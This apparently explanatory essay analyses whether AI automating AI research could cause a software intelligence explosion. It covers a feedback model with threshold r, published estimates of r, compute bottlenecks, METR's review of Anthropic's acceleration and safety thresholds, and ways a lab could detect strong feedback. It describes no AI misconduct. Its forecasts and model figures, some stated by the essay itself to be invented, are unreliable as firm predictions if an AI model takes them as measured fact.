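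Yudkowsky accepted that the loss curves were smooth but thought they were little use for predicting anything important. He argued that extending a smooth trend in the brain size of human ancestors over a million years would not have shown when people would land on the Moon. Even a catastrophe might have smooth underlying trends that somebody could point out afterwards. GPT-3 was an awkward example for both sides. Its performance on a standard collection of text was only a year or two ahead of the trend, but nobody had forecast from that trend that it would learn new tasks from a few examples in a prompt.

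Christiano offered to make predictions about revenue and benchmarks as well as loss, and asked Yudkowsky to name a measurable ability that he expected to improve suddenly. Yudkowsky replied that the right milestones are much easier to identify afterwards. They did record one disagreement, about whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the standard in July 2025. This result favors Yudkowsky by a factor of about two, which is modest evidence for his overall view of the future.

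The debate was mostly about whether particular abilities follow smoothly from loss. Yudkowsky's doubts about this have held up well for single abilities, but less well for averages over many tasks. Smoothness doesn't determine how fast progress will be, though, so gradualists can be right that progress is smooth and it can still become explosive. For example, the curve 1/(1 − t) has no jump or kink before t = 1, where it becomes infinite.

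### The feedback condition

A simple model shows when self-improvement speeds up. Let S be software efficiency, the amount of useful AI work that a fixed stock of chips can do relative to some starting date. Let I be the cumulative research effort behind it. Suppose that

S = I^r.

Each doubling of cumulative effort then brings r doublings of efficiency. Suppose also that AI does all the research, so that the effort added at any moment is proportional to S. With a suitable unit of time,

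dI/dt = S = I^r.

Starting from I = 1, the solution for any r other than 1 is

I = [1 + (1 − r) × t]^(1/(1 − r)).

If r is below 1, cumulative effort grows as a power of time, which is slower than exponential. At r = 0.8, for example, it grows as the fifth power. If r is exactly 1, the solution is the exponential e^t. If r is above 1, the bracket shrinks to zero at t = 1/(r − 1), when effort becomes infinite.

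The difference is easier to see in doubling times. Cumulative effort, I, grows at the rate I^(r−1), and S grows r times as fast. In terms of S, its growth rate is r × S^(1 − 1/r), so each doubling of S takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Doubling of software efficiency | Months if r = 0.8 | Months if r = 1 | Months if r = 1.2 |
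|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12.0 | 12 | 12.0 |
| 2nd | 14.3 | 12 | 10.7 |
| 3rd | 17.0 | 12 | 9.5 |
| 5th | 24.0 | 12 | 7.6 |
| 10th | 57.1 | 12 | 4.2 |
| All ten together | 295 | 120 | 75 |

At r = 1.2, all the doublings after the tenth fit into another 35 months. The model has certainly stopped being valid by then, since no program can be infinitely efficient. An explosion in the mathematical sense can also begin slowly. At r = 1.2, progress becomes twice as fast only after six doublings, a 64-fold gain in efficiency, which take over four and a half years. A larger r would shorten the process, and at r = 2 all the doublings would take less than three and a half years in total.

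The model depends on five doubtful assumptions: AI has completely replaced human researchers, the number of chips is fixed, r never changes, research needs nothing except thought, and an improvement is available as soon as somebody finds it. While people still do part of the work, only the AI's part grows with S, so the feedback is weaker. New base models also take months to train. By the tenth doubling in the last column, efficiency doubles in about the time one large pretraining run takes.

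Progress is faster if the stock of chips grows rather than staying fixed. If the stock doubles every two years and r is 0.8, software efficiency eventually settles into doubling every six months. So even an r below 1 would allow very fast progress after full automation, but the pace would depend on a continuing supply of new chips.

### Estimates of r

In principle, we can measure r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of cumulative research effort. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8.4 months. If cumulative effort on language models doubled every 12 months over the same period (an invented figure), r would be 12/8.4, or about 1.4. Their confidence interval of 5 to 14 months would put r between 0.9 and 2.4. If effort instead doubled every 8 months, the central estimate would fall to 0.95. Effort is at least as hard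 to measure as efficiency, because there is no agreed way to add up researchers of different quality or to combine their labor and the chips they use into one measure.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) estimated r for several kinds of software in *Estimating Idea Production*. Their estimates ranged from about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, through 1.4 for computer vision, to about 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson (2025) reviewed such evidence for Forethought in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* and concluded that an explosion from software alone is a real possibility. A later Forethought study, Davidson and Houlden's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), used a range for r from 0.4 to 3.6, centred on 1.2. It estimated a chance of about 60% that full automation would compress more than three years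 of AI progress into less than one. That figure comes from a simulation based on the authors' judgments, so it is better read as a careful opinion than as a measurement.

A historical estimate of r may also be too high. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the largest gains grow with the scale of the run, some of the efficiency gains that Ho and colleagues measured came from new chips rather than new research. If half of the efficiency doublings came from growth in scale, an r of 1.2 would fall to 0.6, below the threshold of 1. The lower figure is the right one for the model of an explosion, because that model holds the chips fixed.

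### Experiments that need compute

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. A company could run a million AI researchers and still have to wait for its experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by the AI-safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

(labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If AI labor grows in proportion to S and research compute stays fixed, the feedback equation becomes dI/dt = I^(0.55 × r). The threshold for an explosion then rises from r = 1 to r = 1/0.55, or about 1.8.

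Whether research compute is effectively fixed depends on how large the experiments have to be. If researchers can test an idea on a model of constant ability, that model takes less compute to train as methods improve, so the same chips can run more experiments as S rises. Both inputs then grow with S, and the condition is again r above 1. If researchers have to test ideas near the size of the newest models, the experiments grow with those models, and the same chips can't run more of them as S rises.

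In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) found that the answer depends almost entirely on how compute is measured. They collected data on research staff and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. When they counted research compute directly, the elasticity was 2.58, so labor can largely replace missing compute. When they instead counted how many frontier-sized experiments the compute could support, it was −0.10, effectively zero, so adding labor doesn't help without adding compute.

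The next table shows what the difference would do, if labor and compute start out equally important and compute stays fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research speed with 10 times the labor | Research speed with 100 times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 35 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 0 | 1 time | 1 time |

At an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of AI labor can do more than double the speed of research. Data from four companies over ten years aren't enough to determine which row is right, and both of Whitfill and Wu's estimates came from a period when AI did almost none of the research.

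If the next big improvement is like the transformer, whose advantage grows with scale, an AI research team with a fixed stock of chips may overlook it. Fitting a scaling law to each method would help, since a steeper slope can show up well below the frontier. But this requires training models of several sizes for each idea, and faults in the smallest runs can distort the slope, as they did in 2020.

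Forethought replies to the bottleneck argument that better researchers get more out of each experiment by choosing it well and stopping it early. If AI doubled what a company learned from the same chips, software progress would be about 37% faster under Greenblatt's formula, even if AI did nothing else. But better judgment wouldn't remove the bottleneck, because a method that outperforms others in small experiments still has to do so in a frontier run.

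### The acceleration at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the closest look outsiders have had at AI speeding up AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

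The public evidence that the pace of progress has doubled comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for that lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Mowshowitz notes that including the most recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and argues that they rule out a one-time jump at Mythos followed by a return to the old rate. These models also have no release delay, which makes the end of the trend line steeper.

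METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and thinks other factors influenced its start in late 2025. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year. Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted evidence that, in its words quoted by METR, "could accelerate other AI developers". By dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor.

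The other public evidence is weaker. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Surveys of staff are not much better. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that its survey provided little evidence because of the small sample and the coarseness and framing of the questions. People are also poor judges of their own speed. In METR's trial of early-2025 tools, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools are far better now, but surveys still rely on people's estimates of their own speed.

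Expert opinion changed a lot during 2026. Earlier in the year, Todd argued in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI was making researchers more productive, but probably not by enough to explain Mythos. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Meeting it requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI automating the research as a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic already has (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed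 that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### How much faster the researchers must be

Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Overall progress comes from training compute and better methods. If each used to supply half of it and only methods have sped up, methods must now improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra allows for methods improving two to three times as fast. Better methods come from labor and experiments. If these matter equally and experiment compute is unchanged, tripling the rate of improvement takes nine times the labor, and doubling it takes four times.

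That is the boost needed at the start, but it has to keep growing to maintain the new pace, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra therefore guesses that AI now multiplies research labor by about ten, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report a factor of about 12. The staff figure gives that guess only limited support, because it is a self-report of the kind that METR distrusts.

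Tadepalli disputes the assumption about experiments, because a company whose researchers suddenly become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips. Under Greenblatt's formula, making methods improve 2.5 times as fast takes 5.3 times the labor if research compute stays on its old trend, but only 1.7 times the labor if research compute is four times what it would have been on that trend. Tadepalli estimates that allowing for such an increase reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. This doesn't contradict METR's conclusion about training compute, because chips for experiments come out of a different budget.

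The dispute matters because, if extra research compute supplied much of the gain, the feedback depends partly on buying chips, and a company can't double its chip purchases every few months. Money limits AI labor too. dprkay points to an OpenAI chart in which a 90th-percentile researcher's daily spending on AI output doubled in about five weeks, to $7,500. Even if the true cost is a tenth of the list price, companies can afford only a few more doublings unless AI labor gets cheaper.

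### The forecast for 2027

According to a summary by overfeed.news, Pachocki writes that OpenAI could conceivably see "a similar avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" as soon as 2027. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports this as a warning that AI-driven research could trigger rapid breakthroughs in training.

The forecast deserves attention because OpenAI's chief scientist knows which methods are working in small runs and have not yet reached a product. But "conceivably" means only that something is possible, and gives no probability. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026, but this doesn't settle the question, because a company applying a backlog of delayed improvements would produce the same acceleration. An avalanche in 2027 could also come from a single batch of good ideas. It would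 be evidence of feedback only if AI had found most of those ideas and the next batch arrived sooner.

### What a training team would notice first

A training team would probably see strong feedback in its small runs months before customers saw it in products. The team could test for it by retraining the same small models every quarter with its best current methods and recording how much compute they need to reach a fixed loss. The compute needed halves at regular intervals under ordinary progress, but under strong feedback those intervals keep getting shorter, even when the team's supply of chips for experiments grows no faster than before. The improvements also have to hold in larger runs, or the team has only become better at training small models.

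If compute is the bottleneck, the first sign would be a growing queue of well-designed experiments waiting for chips. The compute needed to reach the fixed loss would still be falling at its old pace, even though researchers might feel ten times as productive.

Weak feedback would be very hard to detect at first. In the earlier table, the second doubling is only 1.3 months shorter when r is 1.2 than when r is 1. If the team can measure its efficiency only to within 20%, the timing is uncertain by about three months.

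A sudden speed-up, however, doesn't require feedback. Suppose cumulative research effort used to double every year, and AI triples the rate at which the company adds to it, but the multiplier never rises above three. Methods then improve twice as fast as before in the first year, but only 1.3 times as fast in the second and 1.1 times as fast in the third. (If half of overall progress comes from chips, and their pace doesn't change, AI has to multiply the rate by seven to double overall progress, and the effect fades in a similar way.) METR's estimate is good evidence that Anthropic sped up and fair evidence that AI helped, but it covers only about one year, so we can't tell from it whether the boost will fade or compound.

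Fitting curves to benchmark scores has the same weakness. Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of capability and compared how well they predicted data left out of the fit. The curves included straight lines and hyperbolas, which become infinite at a finite date. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because reasoning models arrived. A new training method, a larger family of models or a burst of hiring can each cause a one-time acceleration. dprkay also suspects that benchmark designers and AI developers influence the trend by reacting to each other.

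A company could measure how much AI contributes to its research by withholding its best models from a random selection of projects and comparing the results. Learning what happens once AI already does most of the research is harder, because the transition itself speeds up progress whatever r is. If progress kept accelerating after that point while research compute stayed on its old trend, r would have to be high enough to overcome the bottleneck. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing the share of AI research that AI performs and how the company allocates its compute. To calculate whether the feedback is growing or dying away, outsiders would also need to know how much compute it takes each quarter to reach a fixed loss.
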